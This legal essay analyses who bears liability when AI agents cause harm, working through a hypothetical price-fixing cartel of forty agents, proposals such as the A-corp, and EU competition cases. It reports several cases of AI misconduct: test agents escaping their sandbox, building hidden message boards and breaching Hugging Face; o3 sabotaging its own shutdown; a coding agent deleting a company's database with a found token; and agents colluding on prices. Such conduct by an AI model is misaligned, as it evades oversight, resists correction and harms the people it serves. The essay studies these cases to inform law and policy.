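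Mukherjee and Chang propose Operational Agency, a way of organising evidence after harm has occurred. A court would examine three features of an AI system in place of what it would normally look for in a person. The system's pursuit of goals stands in for intent, its capacity to predict outcomes for foresight, and its safety design for the care a person should take. The court would not find that the software had a mind or should be held liable. Mukherjee and Chang call the idea a "permeable legal fiction" because the court looks through the software to the people who shaped it.

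The court would then draw a causal graph showing how the people, companies and AI systems involved influenced one another. Working back from the harm, it would attach the evidence about goals, foresight and safety to the relevant systems and divide the fault among the developer, anyone who retrained the model, the business that deployed it and the user. Suppose CreatorBot had no check for copyrighted material. The court would trace that gap in the safety design to the developer if the developer never built a check, or to the deploying business if the business switched it off. If the user had told CreatorBot to get around paywalls, part of its goal would have come from the user. The same evidence could clear a developer whose safety design was sound.

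This fits machine-only spaces better than a framework built around one conversation, and Mukherjee and Chang include an algorithmic cartel among their five case studies. But the graph is only as reliable as the records behind it. Forty AI agents can form 780 pairs, and the evidence about what passed between them may be spread among forty owners, several developers and a host. Even with a complete graph, a judge would still have to decide how much of the fault belongs to a developer whose model was slightly too agreeable and how much to an owner who never checked what it was doing.

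### Mobley v. Workday

Both proposals come from scholars, and neither is law. A federal court in California has meanwhile found a more direct basis for a claim against one software company. Derek Mobley applied for more than a hundred jobs with employers that used screening software from Workday, and received one rejection at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after applying. He sued Workday, alleging that its software discriminated against applicants by race, age and disability.

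Workday argued that it was not the employer, but American discrimination statutes also cover an employer's agents. In July 2024 the court allowed Mobley to argue that Workday was one. On the facts he alleged, employers had handed part of a traditional hiring task, rejecting candidates, to Workday's software. The court saw no good reason to treat a decision differently because software had made it. In May 2025 it allowed the age claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated.

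In *Mobley*, the legal agent is the company that supplied the software. This avoids the problem that software cannot consent to be anyone's legal agent, since a company can consent and can pay. The same reasoning might apply to a company that runs a negotiating service for its customers, but it is harder to apply to a developer who publishes a program and has no further part in how people use it. The case also depends on statutes that mention agents, and many laws under which an outsider might sue do not mention them.

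### The suits against OpenAI

The largest test of a developer's responsibility concerns OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. In July 2026, AI agents it was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. California alleges that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. The agents gained access to five customer datasets.

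Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit, sued first, on 29 September. It relies on California's computer crime law and on section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code, which took effect in January. That section bars anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from defending themselves by arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. It covers principals as well as developers but, as Yao points out, does not settle how to divide responsibility among them.

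LASST's account of the weeks before the attack bears on whether OpenAI could have foreseen it. According to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the agents allegedly turned an internal software tool into a hidden message board, reached the internet through it by 26 May and took control of it on 26 June. OpenAI took the tool offline on 5 July and resumed the tests two days later, and the agents soon built another message board. If this is right, the agents had made a machine-only space inside the company's network, and the company had already shut it down once before the attack on Hugging Face.

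LASST was not the victim, but to sue under California's Unfair Competition Law it must show that it suffered an injury. It points to the dozens of hours its staff spent briefing people about the incident. It asks for court orders, not damages. Its founder said it sued because Hugging Face, the obvious plaintiff, had not sued. An injured company may have commercial reasons not to sue a powerful developer, so liability that depends on private lawsuits can fail even when it is clear who caused the harm.

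On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed the state's own suit against OpenAI, which does not depend on Hugging Face or on diverted staff time. It relies on the same competition law and also alleges a public nuisance, meaning an interference with rights that the community shares. Bonta alleges that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of AI agents during testing, but had disclosed only 27 to the public. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports a further allegation that OpenAI deliberately left out or removed protections while training and experimenting with its models, and ignored obvious signs that agents had escaped. The state wants orders to stop these practices, the surrender of any resulting profits, and penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant.

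OpenAI calls the LASST suit "completely without merit". *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI responded to California by saying the state was singling it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. The company also pointed to the technical reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened. Its point about other laboratories is a weak defence, since it suggests that the danger was well known. Both suits are at an early stage, and no court has found that OpenAI broke the law. A separate suit that Florida filed in June does plead negligence and strict liability, but it concerns ChatGPT, not the attack on Hugging Face (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026).

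Even a clear win for California would not settle the hardest question, which is how to divide the blame when one company builds an agent and someone else deploys it. That question doesn't arise here because OpenAI built the agents, used them for its own purposes and ran the environment they escaped from. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, finds essential gaps in liability when the builder and deployer are different, especially for model developers. Anthropic also warned in September that liability for autonomous AI is an open legal question, as Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*.

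### What Moltbook's terms can and cannot do

Hosts have tried to define their own responsibility by contract. Moltbook's original terms made AI agents "responsible" for what they posted and their owners responsible for monitoring them. After Meta bought the site in March, new terms made owners "solely responsible" for their agents.

The original wording had little legal effect, because an AI agent cannot accept terms or pay for breaking them. The new wording has more, because Meta can cite the terms an owner accepted if she sues it over something her own agent did on Moltbook. A contract can also require a user to reimburse the host for a judgment won by somebody else, although most individual owners could not pay a large one.

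But a contract binds only the people who make it. Someone whom Moltbook agents defame, or who buys an overpriced ticket, never accepted the terms and loses no rights under them. Meta and the owners can agree between themselves who should bear a loss, but their agreement cannot remove any claim an outsider has against Meta. The terms might even help the outsider sue the owner, since an owner who has accepted sole responsibility for an agent will find it harder to argue that she had no reason to watch it.

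If a user sent a Muse agent to Moltbook, Meta would have trained the model, supplied the agent and run the forum, but the forum's terms would still describe the user as solely responsible. A court deciding a third party's claim would have no reason to accept that description.

### Admitting unmoderated agents as a choice

The argument for holding the host responsible is that an unmoderated space results from the host's choices. The host decides whether each AI agent needs a verified owner, how fast it may post, whether agents may exchange private messages and whether anyone reviews what they write. Moltbook's cap on new agents sharply reduced their activity, so such decisions have effects. A host that could impose limits but does not has also made a decision about the risk to outsiders.

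Hosts can reply that they only provide a place to meet, like a landlord who rents out a meeting room and is not normally liable for what the tenants plot there. This comparison becomes weaker the more a host directs the agents. Moltbook, for example, sends agents a new list of things to do every half hour through the heartbeat.

In the United States, hosts would probably rely on section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. The law was written in 1996 on the assumption that this provider is a "person or entity" responsible for creating the information, but an AI agent is not a person. A court could solve this by treating the agent's owner as the provider. Moltbook would then be in much the same position as any other forum when an agent posts a lie.

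The protection does not cover information that the service itself helped to create, even in part. The host wrote the checklist that Moltbook sends to agents, so a claim that the checklist caused the harm would stand a better chance than a claim about the posts. If Meta's own model wrote the post, an injured person could argue that Meta had helped to create it. Some American courts have also allowed claims about the design of an online service when the complaint did not depend on what users posted. A claim that a host should have verified owners might qualify, but if the harm came from the content of the agents' messages, the host would argue that the claim was really about publishing them.

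European law protects hosts on different conditions. Under the Digital Services Act, a host is not liable for illegal content it stores for a user if it does not know about the content and acts quickly once it does. Member states may not require hosts to monitor everything. So a European host that left the agents alone would usually be protected until somebody complained, but it would lose that protection if it ignored a specific and well-founded complaint. A host also loses protection if the user acts under its authority or control. Owners do not do so in the ordinary sense, but their agents carry out the host's checklist, and an injured person could argue that this amounts to acting under its authority or control.

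Both laws were written to protect human speech. Without them, a host might delete lawful posts to avoid being sued over unlawful ones. That concern is weaker when software wrote the posts and no human chose the words, but it still applies because owners may use AI agents to say things they want said, and people read Moltbook too.

### Open models, misuse and lost services

The most serious objection to relying on developers is that there may be no developer able to pay. An owner can download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone may copy, and run it with free software on her own computer. The people who released these programs may be volunteers, live abroad or have no assets worth pursuing. They also cannot correct a copy that someone has downloaded and changed. Yao accepts that when the liable party cannot pay, compulsory insurance or a compensation fund would serve victims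 better than dividing fault more finely. Victims can still seek payment from a solvent host if the agents met on its site, but agents can also deal with one another directly over the open internet, without a host.

This is a reason not to rely on developers alone, but a poor one for excusing developers who are solvent and keep control of their product, as Meta does with Muse. Heavy liability for these developers could, however, push users towards free software with fewer safeguards and nobody to sue.

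Developers also object that they should not be held responsible for what users choose to do. An owner who writes "agree a minimum price with the others" into an instruction file causes the harm much more directly than the company that trained the model. Product law already accounts for this by judging a product against the uses its manufacturer could reasonably foresee. But some misuse is easy to foresee. For instance, a developer that knows how often users turn off permission requests cannot treat those requests as a complete safeguard.

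Finally, liability could deprive the public of useful services. A host that was liable for every message might close its forum to small users or shut it down, and a developer might remove its agent's ability to negotiate. Forums where AI agents swap technical tips do some good, and most of the posts harm nobody. This objection is strongest against a rule that would make hosts and developers pay for all harm, however careful they were. It is much weaker against a duty to take specific, inexpensive precautions, such as acting on complaints.

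### The developer and the host of the ticket forum

The ticket buyers would have a hard time suing the developer. The European directive does not cover their loss, and courts are reluctant to compensate purely financial harm in negligence, which also protects the reseller. The buyers' case would be stronger if the developer had released its agents even though its own tests showed them settling on high prices. They could then argue that the developer knew of the danger, as California argues about OpenAI, and a regulator might take up the case under consumer protection law, as California has done.

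The claim against the host depends on what it did. If it only opened the forum and received no complaints, both American and European law would probably protect it. If a buyer reported the minimum price and the host did nothing for a month, it could lose its protection in Europe, but section 230 has no similar rule about notice. If its checklist told the agents to compare prices and avoid undercutting one another, the host would face a serious risk of liability in both places, because the harm would come from its own instructions.

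A single reseller is liable for at most the $5,000 her own customers lost, and suing these companies would partly solve that problem. A developer whose model ran thirty of the forty agents could be sued for $150,000. The host brought all forty together, so it is the only defendant besides the group itself whose conduct is connected to the whole $200,000.

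## The view that the agent itself, or a company built around it, answers

Suppose the reseller had forbidden her AI agent to discuss prices, checked its posts every week and noticed nothing odd. Suppose too that the developer had tested its model for collusion and found none, and that the host had acted on every complaint. If the forty agents still settled on a minimum price, the buyers would have lost $200,000 and probably could not show that anyone had been careless. Some writers would make the AI agent itself liable in such cases.

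### Harm with nobody at fault

Andreas Matthias named this problem the "responsibility gap" in 2004. As Krook (2026) summarises his argument in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, a machine that learns can behave in ways its manufacturer could neither foresee nor control, so the manufacturer is harder to blame than it would be for an ordinary defect. Matthias concludes that society must either ban such machines or accept that sometimes nobody is responsible for what they do.

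Civil law offers a third option, strict liability. A legislature could make the manufacturer or the owner pay for unforeseeable harm even if they were not to blame. Criminal law is less flexible because serious crimes usually require a guilty mind. Krook imagines an AI agent that hires people through freelance websites and divides a crime among them. AI agents already hire people for harmless jobs. On a site called RentAHuman, one advertised for somebody to meet its user at the door of a Barcelona club with a Pepsi. A driver hired this way to move a package may not know what is in it. If the driver doesn't know and the user asked only for something lawful, neither has a guilty mind, and the law does not recognise one in software.

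An English case from 2023 comes close to this. Jaswant Singh Chail told a companion chatbot that he planned to kill the Queen, and the chatbot replied, "That's very wise." Police later caught him with a crossbow. The judge found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason he acted. Krook thinks a human who had sent the same messages would probably have been guilty as an accessory, since English courts treat even very slight encouragement as enough. Chail was still an obvious culprit, so the gap in responsibility concerned only the accessory.

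American hacking laws have a similar difficulty. The law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing this autumn that these laws are poorly equipped to cover what AI agents do, Zweifel-Keegan reports in *A view from DC*. The main federal statute applies to a person who "intentionally" accesses a computer, but the person behind an AI agent may not have intended the access.

Krook still rejects punishing the software, mainly because it would be impractical. He would widen people's liability instead. Users and hired workers would be strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge. Anyone who knowingly bypassed a model's safeguards would commit an offence of intent, and developers would face strict liability offences for harm to the public.

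### Thin and thick identity

Arbel and colleagues think that widening human liability will not be enough. They begin with the problem of deciding what counts as one agent, which any plan to make AI agents liable must solve.

In their example, set in 2030, a man lets an AI agent speed up his home internet. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model, and sends out a cluster of cheap open-source agents to examine nearby routers. Three months later the FBI comes to his door because his home has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. The open-source agents no longer exist. The logs show that something calling itself "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)" approved the connection, but nobody admits to running it. The seventeen copies might count as one agent, as seventeen, or as parts of a single agent that includes the other company's model.

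Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identification. Thin identity ties an AI agent's act to a human, much as banks must identify their customers. Thick identity identifies the AI agent itself as a lasting unit with coherent goals. Anyone suing the owner needs thin identity, while a court would need thick identity to penalise the agent.

Arbel and colleagues defend the need for thick identity with an example about Wal-Mart. Suppose a Wal-Mart employee goes on a murderous rampage, and the law can hold only the company liable. Wal-Mart should sometimes pay, for instance if a manager ignored warning signs. But it usually cannot know what an employee secretly plans, and it cannot watch everyone all the time. The employee knows the plan and can prevent the murder by not committing it, so the law needs a way to influence the employee directly. Arbel and colleagues argue that owners and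 developers are often in Wal-Mart's position. They cite research in which AI agents trained to trade shares developed pump-and-dump schemes, which push up a price before selling, although no human had asked for them.

The comparison makes the people behind an AI agent seem more helpless than they are. A developer can retrain a model and an owner can keep logs, whereas Wal-Mart cannot retrain an employee's character or read a complete record of what the employee has done. Both remedies are imperfect, so agents will still do some harm that no human could reasonably have prevented, but less than the murder example suggests.

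Penalties also have to reach the right target. Arbel and colleagues imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna gets the blame whenever either of them misbehaves. If Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. If each twin is equally content whenever *either* of them gets what she wants, punishing one while the other succeeds deters neither, so the law must punish both. A court therefore has to know which copies and helpers share an AI agent's goals before it can deter the agent.

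Nobody can read those goals directly from a model, and behaviour is an uncertain guide. Arbel and colleagues point to experiments by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted did so more often when researchers told them that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again. This suggests that at least some models treat their copies as relevant to their own survival, but a court could not tell from it where one agent ends and another begins.

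### The algorithmic corporation

Arbel and colleagues propose to avoid the question by creating a new kind of company, the algorithmic corporation or A-corp, which humans would own and AI agents would run. Like an ordinary company, it could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Its owners would have to disclose their identities, and a sale of the A-corp would take effect only once publicly recorded.

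An ordinary company acts through people the law can identify, such as directors and employees, whereas an A-corp would act through a digital certificate. The owner would give a secret key to an AI agent that serves as manager, and whoever holds the key could sign contracts or spend money in the A-corp's name. An act would legally count as the A-corp's if and only if it had a valid signature, even if the AI agent that signed had ignored its manager's wishes. The A-corp therefore could not disown a signed act by arguing that the AI agent had acted outside the scope of its employment.

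The manager can pass limited permissions to other AI agents. In the home internet example, one copy might be allowed to inspect the network settings but not change them, while another could spend up to $100. A bank or shop would check the signature against a public register and refuse anything outside the permission. The bank or shop would not need to know whether it was dealing with the same copy as yesterday. After an accident, investigators could follow the signatures back to the manager's key and from there to the owner.

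The technology is ordinary. Websites prove their identity to browsers with similar certificates billions of times a day, and office software gives employees different levels of access. Wyoming and Tennessee also provide partial legal precedents by recognising organisations governed by a computer program.

Arbel and colleagues expect some owners to adopt A-corps voluntarily, but think the law will eventually have to require them, because some people cannot check an AI agent's credentials, such as a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car, and others, such as money launderers, would prefer not to. They would require AI agents to present an A-corp's credentials for economically significant acts, and require businesses and platforms to check them. A business that failed to check might share liability for the harm.

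### Would an A-corp respond to a penalty?

Thin identity follows from the design, because every A-corp has a named owner. Thick identity depends on a longer argument, which has six premises.

1. AI agents pursue goals, and they change course when one way of reaching a goal becomes more costly.
2. Whatever its goal, an AI agent needs resources, above all computing power, without which it cannot run.
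3. The law allows AI agents to hold and spend resources only through A-corps.
4. When an A-corp causes harm, a court can take its assets.
5. The AI agents that control an A-corp can judge, at least roughly, what might cost it money and which other AI agents share their goals.
6. A-corps whose controllers judge badly lose their assets, run out of computing power and disappear.

If all six are true, the controllers will give wide permissions only to AI agents that share their goals and narrow ones to the rest, just as company founders trust partners with more than they trust stock clerks with. The A-corps that survive will behave like single agents with stable goals, and the threat of damages will influence them much as it influences an ordinary company, without any court needing to work out an AI agent's goals.

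Premises 3 and 4 describe laws that a legislature could pass. The others are claims about how AI systems behave. Nobody has tested the whole argument, because no A-corps exist yet.

There is some evidence that AI agents respond to penalties. In an online simulation by Arbel and colleagues, visitors can change the legal penalties and watch language models change their behaviour. But a model that reacts to a penalty described in a short game may not react to a lawsuit that could arrive in two years. An AI agent told to sell a batch of tickets by Friday may have no use for the A-corp's money after that, so the threat of losing it may not deter the agent.

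Agents need computing power, but they can get it without an A-corp. An OpenClaw agent runs on its owner's computer. If the owner also pays for the electricity and the model, a court could take all the A-corp's assets without stopping the agent. Arbel and colleagues also concede in a footnote that an owner might withdraw all the A-corp's assets as dividends and close it, which would leave its AI agents with nothing to protect. They suggest that a sensible owner might instead let the agents spend some of the money on their own goals, as a kind of salary.

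The claim that AI agents can recognise one another's goals is the least certain. Arbel and colleagues cite early research suggesting that language models have some access to their own internal states, but admit that an AI agent may know its own goals no better than humans do, and other agents' goals even less well. Where judgement fails, they rely on selection to remove badly run A-corps. But selection works only after failures, and other people may bear the losses. It also favours whatever makes money, so if courts rarely discover a certain kind of wrong, the A-corps that commit it will grow faster than those that don't.

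### The objections that the proposal anticipates

An obvious objection is that fines work on people because they dread losing money, and software doesn't dread anything. Arbel and colleagues reply that their argument depends only on behaviour. Even bacteria swim towards nutrients and away from toxins, and we need not assume they want anything. This answers the charge that they treat software as human, but it leaves open whether AI agents will behave as the argument requires.

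AI safety researchers worry that a system might behave well only until it is powerful enough to misbehave, and that an A-corp would give it money in the meantime. Arbel and colleagues answer that such a system would try to acquire resources anyway, and that it is better if it does so where courts can see and confiscate them. They also expect A-corps that profit from trade to help defend the legal order against any that turn on it. That seems optimistic, since ordinary companies do not reliably report one another's crimes, and the A-corps in the ticket forum would be profiting from the wrongdoing.

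A related fear is that successful A-corps would own much of the economy. Arbel and colleagues reply that the profits of automation will go to someone in any case, perhaps a few AI companies, and that governments could tax A-corps and redistribute the money. People would keep the vote and could bar A-corps from critical industries.

The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki has argued that businesses run by algorithms should be banned because they would mostly be useful to criminals and would register wherever the rules were weakest. Arbel and colleagues think governments could prevent this by making registration a condition of access to American markets and computing power. That might work for large businesses that need both, but it would do less to stop a hobbyist running an open-weight model on a powerful computer at home.

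### The people behind the company

The harder objections concern how an A-corp would protect its owner. Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability, so an owner would normally lose no more than her stake. They argue that penalising people for harm they could not have prevented deters nothing, and that owners will adopt A-corps more readily if they gain some protection.

Arbel and colleagues list several situations in which an A-corp's owner would still be personally liable. A court could look past the company, which lawyers call piercing the veil, if she had put too little money into it, mixed its money with her own or used it to hide a fraud. She would also be liable for wrongs she had ordered, and the A-corp would not shield anyone who had negligently created a harmful AI system. But the injured person would have to prove one of these things. If courts instead extended the rule on employees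 to AI agents, the owner would pay in full however careful she had been. The victim of a thinly funded A-corp would therefore be worse off under limited liability than under that rule. Arbel and colleagues say they would accept unlimited liability if experience showed the need.

An A-corp with too little money is most dangerous to strangers. A business can ask about its assets and refuse to trade with it, but someone it defames or injures has no such choice. Compulsory insurance or a minimum level of capital would help.

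California has moved the other way. Section 1714.46 of its Civil Code, on which LASST relies against OpenAI, bars the defence that an AI system acted autonomously. The responsibility gap remains, because removing a defence does not prove that the defendant was careless. An A-corp's owner might also escape liability without using that defence, by arguing that the company acted and that she merely owned it. A legislature that wanted both rules would have to decide which prevailed.

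Federal officials have also resisted treating AI agents as actors. Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency. At a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026, he criticised the idea that AI agents "break loose" and have "wills and desires of their own". He said that when companies blamed an agent for escaping their control, the audit trails often showed that somebody had instructed it. Bolt (2026), in *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI*, quotes his conclusion: "The man who wielded the hammer ought to suffer the consequences of his conduct." Zweifel-Keegan reads the speech as a warning that companies use such language to shield themselves from liability. News broke five days later that the FTC would investigate OpenAI and Anthropic over possible harm to consumers (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to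 investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*).

Ferguson's speech is not law, and the hammer is a poor model for some incidents. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an April incident at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. A coding agent had a problem with its login details, found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the company's main database and backups in about nine seconds. Nobody had told it to do this, and PocketOS had given it explicit safety rules. But, as Brinsa notes, the agent never exceeded the access it had. People had left a powerful token within its reach, and the platform did not require confirmation.

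The narrow permissions that Arbel and colleagues describe might well have saved the database, and PocketOS could have used them without turning the agent into a company. Many of the A-corp's attractive features, including the signatures, the spending limits and the named owner, do not depend on legal personhood.

Ferguson's own record also shows that the hammer comparison settles little. In 2024, as a commissioner, he opposed an FTC case against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake reviews. According to Brinsa, Ferguson thinks a company should answer for other people's misuse only if it knows or has reason to know of it. Someone who neither instructed an AI agent nor had reason to expect the harm could make the same argument. Ferguson's approach may therefore leave nobody to pay in exactly the cases for which Arbel and colleagues designed the A-corp.

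In February 2017 the European Parliament suggested making machines "electronic persons" that could be liable for the damage they caused. The European Union's 2024 product liability directive holds manufacturers liable instead, which gives victims a defendant with money, at least for the kinds of harm it covers.

The idea of an A-corp is still not absurd. Arbel and colleagues recall that the ordinary corporation once scandalised jurists, since it had "no soul to be damned, and no body to be kicked". But people run ordinary corporations, and the law can punish them as well as the corporation. If an A-corp commits a wrong that its owner neither ordered nor could have prevented, a court can take the A-corp's money, but no person is to blame.

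### The reseller's A-corp

Under this proposal, the reseller would register an A-corp, put $2,000 into it and give her AI agent the key. The forum would have to check the A-corp's credentials before admitting the agent.

This would help her customers, who would know which company had sold them their tickets and could sue it without proving that she had been careless. It might also make price-fixing law easier to apply. If forty A-corps are legal persons that can make contracts, a court could treat their AI agents' messages as an agreement among forty companies, even though no human agreed to anything.

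Collecting the money would be harder. Her customers lost $5,000, which the A-corp could repay if she had left the overcharge in it. If she had withdrawn the overcharge every week as profit, the A-corp would have only $2,000, and the customers would have to pursue her personally for the other $3,000, with the same difficulties over negligence as before.

The prospect of a penalty might not have kept the A-corp out of the cartel. Suppose there was a one in ten chance that anyone would discover the minimum price, and the only penalty was to repay the $5,000. The expected cost of joining would be $500, against a gain of $5,000, so an AI agent that weighed costs exactly as Arbel and colleagues hope would join. To deter it, the penalty would have to exceed $50,000, far more than this A-corp could pay.

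The permissions would not have stopped the agent either. It was allowed to post in the forum and set her prices, so every step towards the cartel would have had a valid signature.

It is also unclear whether a penalty on her A-corp would influence the others. If thirty of the forty agents run on the same model, they may be less like rivals than like the twins who don't mind which of them succeeds. Taking $2,000 from one A-corp would then do little to deter the rest, and a court would have to penalise all thirty to change what any of them did.

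## The view that everyone whose agent took part shares liability

Under the views so far, the reseller is liable for at most the $5,000 her own customers lost. To recover the other $195,000 from her, the buyers would have to show that she shares responsibility for what all forty AI agents did. They would argue that only the group could have caused the loss. One agent's message that it planned to ask $80 for a seat next week would have harmed nobody, but the forty agents raised the price for everyone by reading such messages and acting on them.

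When many people each contribute a little to a bad outcome, it can be hard to hold any of them responsible. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands. In a government department, for example, dozens of officials may handle a decision, and each can blame the others. Those officials at least share a superior who could have stepped in, but Reid and colleagues warn that when AI agents from different organisations interact, failures can arise that no single organisation's controls cover.

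One answer is that people are responsible for what they knowingly join, whether or not their own part made a difference. Suppose twelve people push a parked car into a river. Eight could have moved it, so any one of the twelve can truthfully say that the car would have gone in without them. Few of us would accept that as an excuse. Each knew what the group was doing and joined in, which seems enough to make each responsible for the sunken car.

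This argument depends on the participants' knowledge. If a thirteenth person leaned on the car to tie a shoelace and happened to help it over the edge, she would not be an accomplice. The reseller who never read the forum resembles her in some ways, but the reseller knowingly sent software that could set her prices into a forum full of her competitors' software. If she should have seen the danger, she was careless, which is a lesser charge than complicity in price-fixing. Her carelessness and her gain may be good reasons to repay her own customers, but they do not explain why she should pay for the other thirty-nine. But if she finds out about the minimum price in March and leaves her agent in the forum, she is knowingly taking part from then on.

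### An agreement that no person made

The usual way to hold people liable for one another's acts is to prove a conspiracy. The injured person must show that two or more people agreed to do something unlawful and that at least one of them acted on the agreement. Everyone who agreed is then liable for all the resulting harm. Under a related rule, called acting in concert, someone who knows that another person is committing a wrong and gives substantial help or encouragement is liable along with the wrongdoer.

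Both rules require a state of mind that none of the resellers had, and it is unclear whether software can supply it. Reid and colleagues describe AI agents as "colluding", but say the word refers to a pattern of behaviour and does not imply human-like intent. A court could instead presume intent, as Ayres and Balkin recommend, and read the agents' messages as it would read the same messages between people.

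There is a good argument for holding all the resellers liable. Under the American model law on electronic transactions, two programs can form a binding contract that no human has read. If the resellers' forty agents had agreed to share the cost of a ticket database, the resellers would probably have had to pay for it. It would be odd if the same agents could never make the resellers liable for an unlawful agreement.

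But the contract would commit each owner only to what her own agent had promised. A conspiracy would also make her liable for what thirty-nine strangers' agents did, and courts normally want proof of a guilty mind before they hold someone liable for what others did. The comparison with contracts is therefore a better argument for making her repay $5,000 than for making her liable for $200,000.

A court could try to impute the missing knowledge. In agency law, what a legal agent knows about a matter within their job generally counts as the principal's knowledge. Otherwise a principal could profit from staying ignorant of what the agent knows. The main exception is for a legal agent who is working against the principal, such as an employee who is stealing from the firm and is unlikely to report it. This exception would not help the reseller, because her AI agent was raising her income.

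It is hard to say what an AI agent knows. The reseller's agent processed the messages about the minimum price and may have saved a note in its memory file. A court could treat that file like an unopened letter in her office, so that it need not decide what the agent knew. But an unopened letter proves only that she could have known about the price. Even if the court treated her as knowing, it would still have to find that she meant to help the others keep to the minimum price.

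Price-fixing law does not always require that much. American antitrust law forbids agreements to fix prices, but not merely copying a competitor's published price. If the forty agents had only watched one another's websites and followed each increase, the buyers would have overpaid just as much but would probably have had no claim. In Europe, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union also covers "concerted practices", in which firms coordinate without quite reaching an agreement. Firms may not reveal their future conduct to competitors, even indirectly, if the aim or effect is to distort normal competition. An AI agent that announced next week's price in the forum could break that rule.

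Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, expect AI agents of different organisations to sometimes cooperate by unlawful means, such as price-fixing, blackmail and insider trading. They complain that courts answer the resulting questions slowly, if at all, but European judges have already answered some of them about price-fixing through shared software.

### The message that some travel agencies never opened

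In 2009, many Lithuanian travel agencies sold package tours through one online booking system, E-TURAS. EU Law Radar's *Case C-74/14, Eturas* reproduces the judgment in the case that resulted. On 25 August, the director of Eturas, the company behind the system, emailed at least one agency and asked it to vote on cutting the online discount from 4% to between 1% and 3%. Two days later, at 12:20 p.m., the system's administrator sent a notice to the agencies' internal mailboxes that, from 2 p.m., the system would automatically cap discounts at 3%. The administrator explained that the cap would help to "normalise the conditions of competition". An agency could still offer customers more than 3%, but only by taking extra technical steps.

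One agency reported the cap to the Lithuanian competition authority. In 2012 the authority imposed fines totalling 5 million litas, about €1.4 million, but spared that agency. It reasoned that any agency that kept using the system without objecting could assume its competitors would apply the cap too. Several agencies replied that they had never read the message. Some said the system brought in only a tiny part of their revenue, and others had sold nothing through it.

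In January 2016 the EU Court of Justice told the Lithuanian courts to consider first whether each agency knew about the cap. Because of the presumption of innocence, they could not infer that an agency ought to have known the message's contents just because the message had been sent. They could presume knowledge if other "objective and consistent" evidence supported it, but they then had to give the agency a realistic chance to prove otherwise, for example by showing that it had not looked at that part of the system or had looked only later.

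If an agency did know about the message, judges could presume that it had taken part in the price-fixing, even though it had never replied or spoken to a competitor. The agency could rebut the presumption by showing that it had publicly distanced itself from the cap, reported it to the authorities or systematically given discounts above 3%. No agency could tell who else had received the message, so the court accepted that a clear objection to the administrator might be enough.

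Later that year, Lithuania's Supreme Administrative Court applied the test. As Lawrance and Linsner (2017) report in *Eturas*, it held liable only the agencies that had known about the cap and not opposed it. It cleared those that had objected and those whose knowledge the authority could not prove. The court's work was easier because some agencies had admitted knowing. Lawrance and Linsner say it remains unclear what evidence would be enough without an admission, and they warn businesses that deliberately avoiding knowledge might not protect them.

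The ticket forum closely resembles this mailbox, but its readers are software. A travel agent could leave a message unopened for months, whereas an AI agent set to run every 30 minutes checks the feed all day. If a court treats the software's reading as the owner's, no reseller can say that the message went unread, and all forty are in the same position as the travel agencies that knew and kept quiet. If the court counts only what a human has read, all forty are in the position of the agencies whose knowledge nobody could prove, and none of them pays.

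*Eturas* does not decide between these results, because in that case either a person opened each mailbox or nobody did. The presumption of innocence is a strong reason to count only human knowledge when a government wants to fine the resellers, but a weaker one when the buyers only want their money back.

### The contractor that wrote all three bids

Whether an owner is treated as having read what its software read depends partly on whether the software is part of the owner's business. In *VM Remonts*, six months after *Eturas*, the same court ruled on a similar question about people.

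The Latvian city of Jūrmala asked for bids to supply food to kindergartens. According to the law firm Steptoe, a company called Pārtikas kompānija drafted a bid, including its prices, and sent it to a legal adviser for help. The adviser passed the draft to a subcontractor that, unknown to Pārtikas kompānija, was also preparing bids for the company's two competitors. An employee of the subcontractor used the draft to set one competitor's price about 5% lower, and the other's about 5% below that. The Latvian competition authority fined all three bidders. A lower court cancelled Pārtikas kompānija's fine, and the Latvian Supreme Court asked the EU court when a firm is liable for a contractor's collusion.

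The EU court distinguished between employees and independent contractors. An employee works under the firm's direction and is part of it, so an employee's collusion is the firm's own. An independent contractor is a separate business. Its client is liable for its collusion in only three situations:

- the contractor was in fact working under the client's direction or control;
- the client knew what its competitors and the contractor were aiming at and intended to contribute;
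- the client could reasonably have foreseen the collusion and was prepared to accept the risk.

A client does not meet the condition about intent if the contractor used its prices in competitors' bids without telling it.

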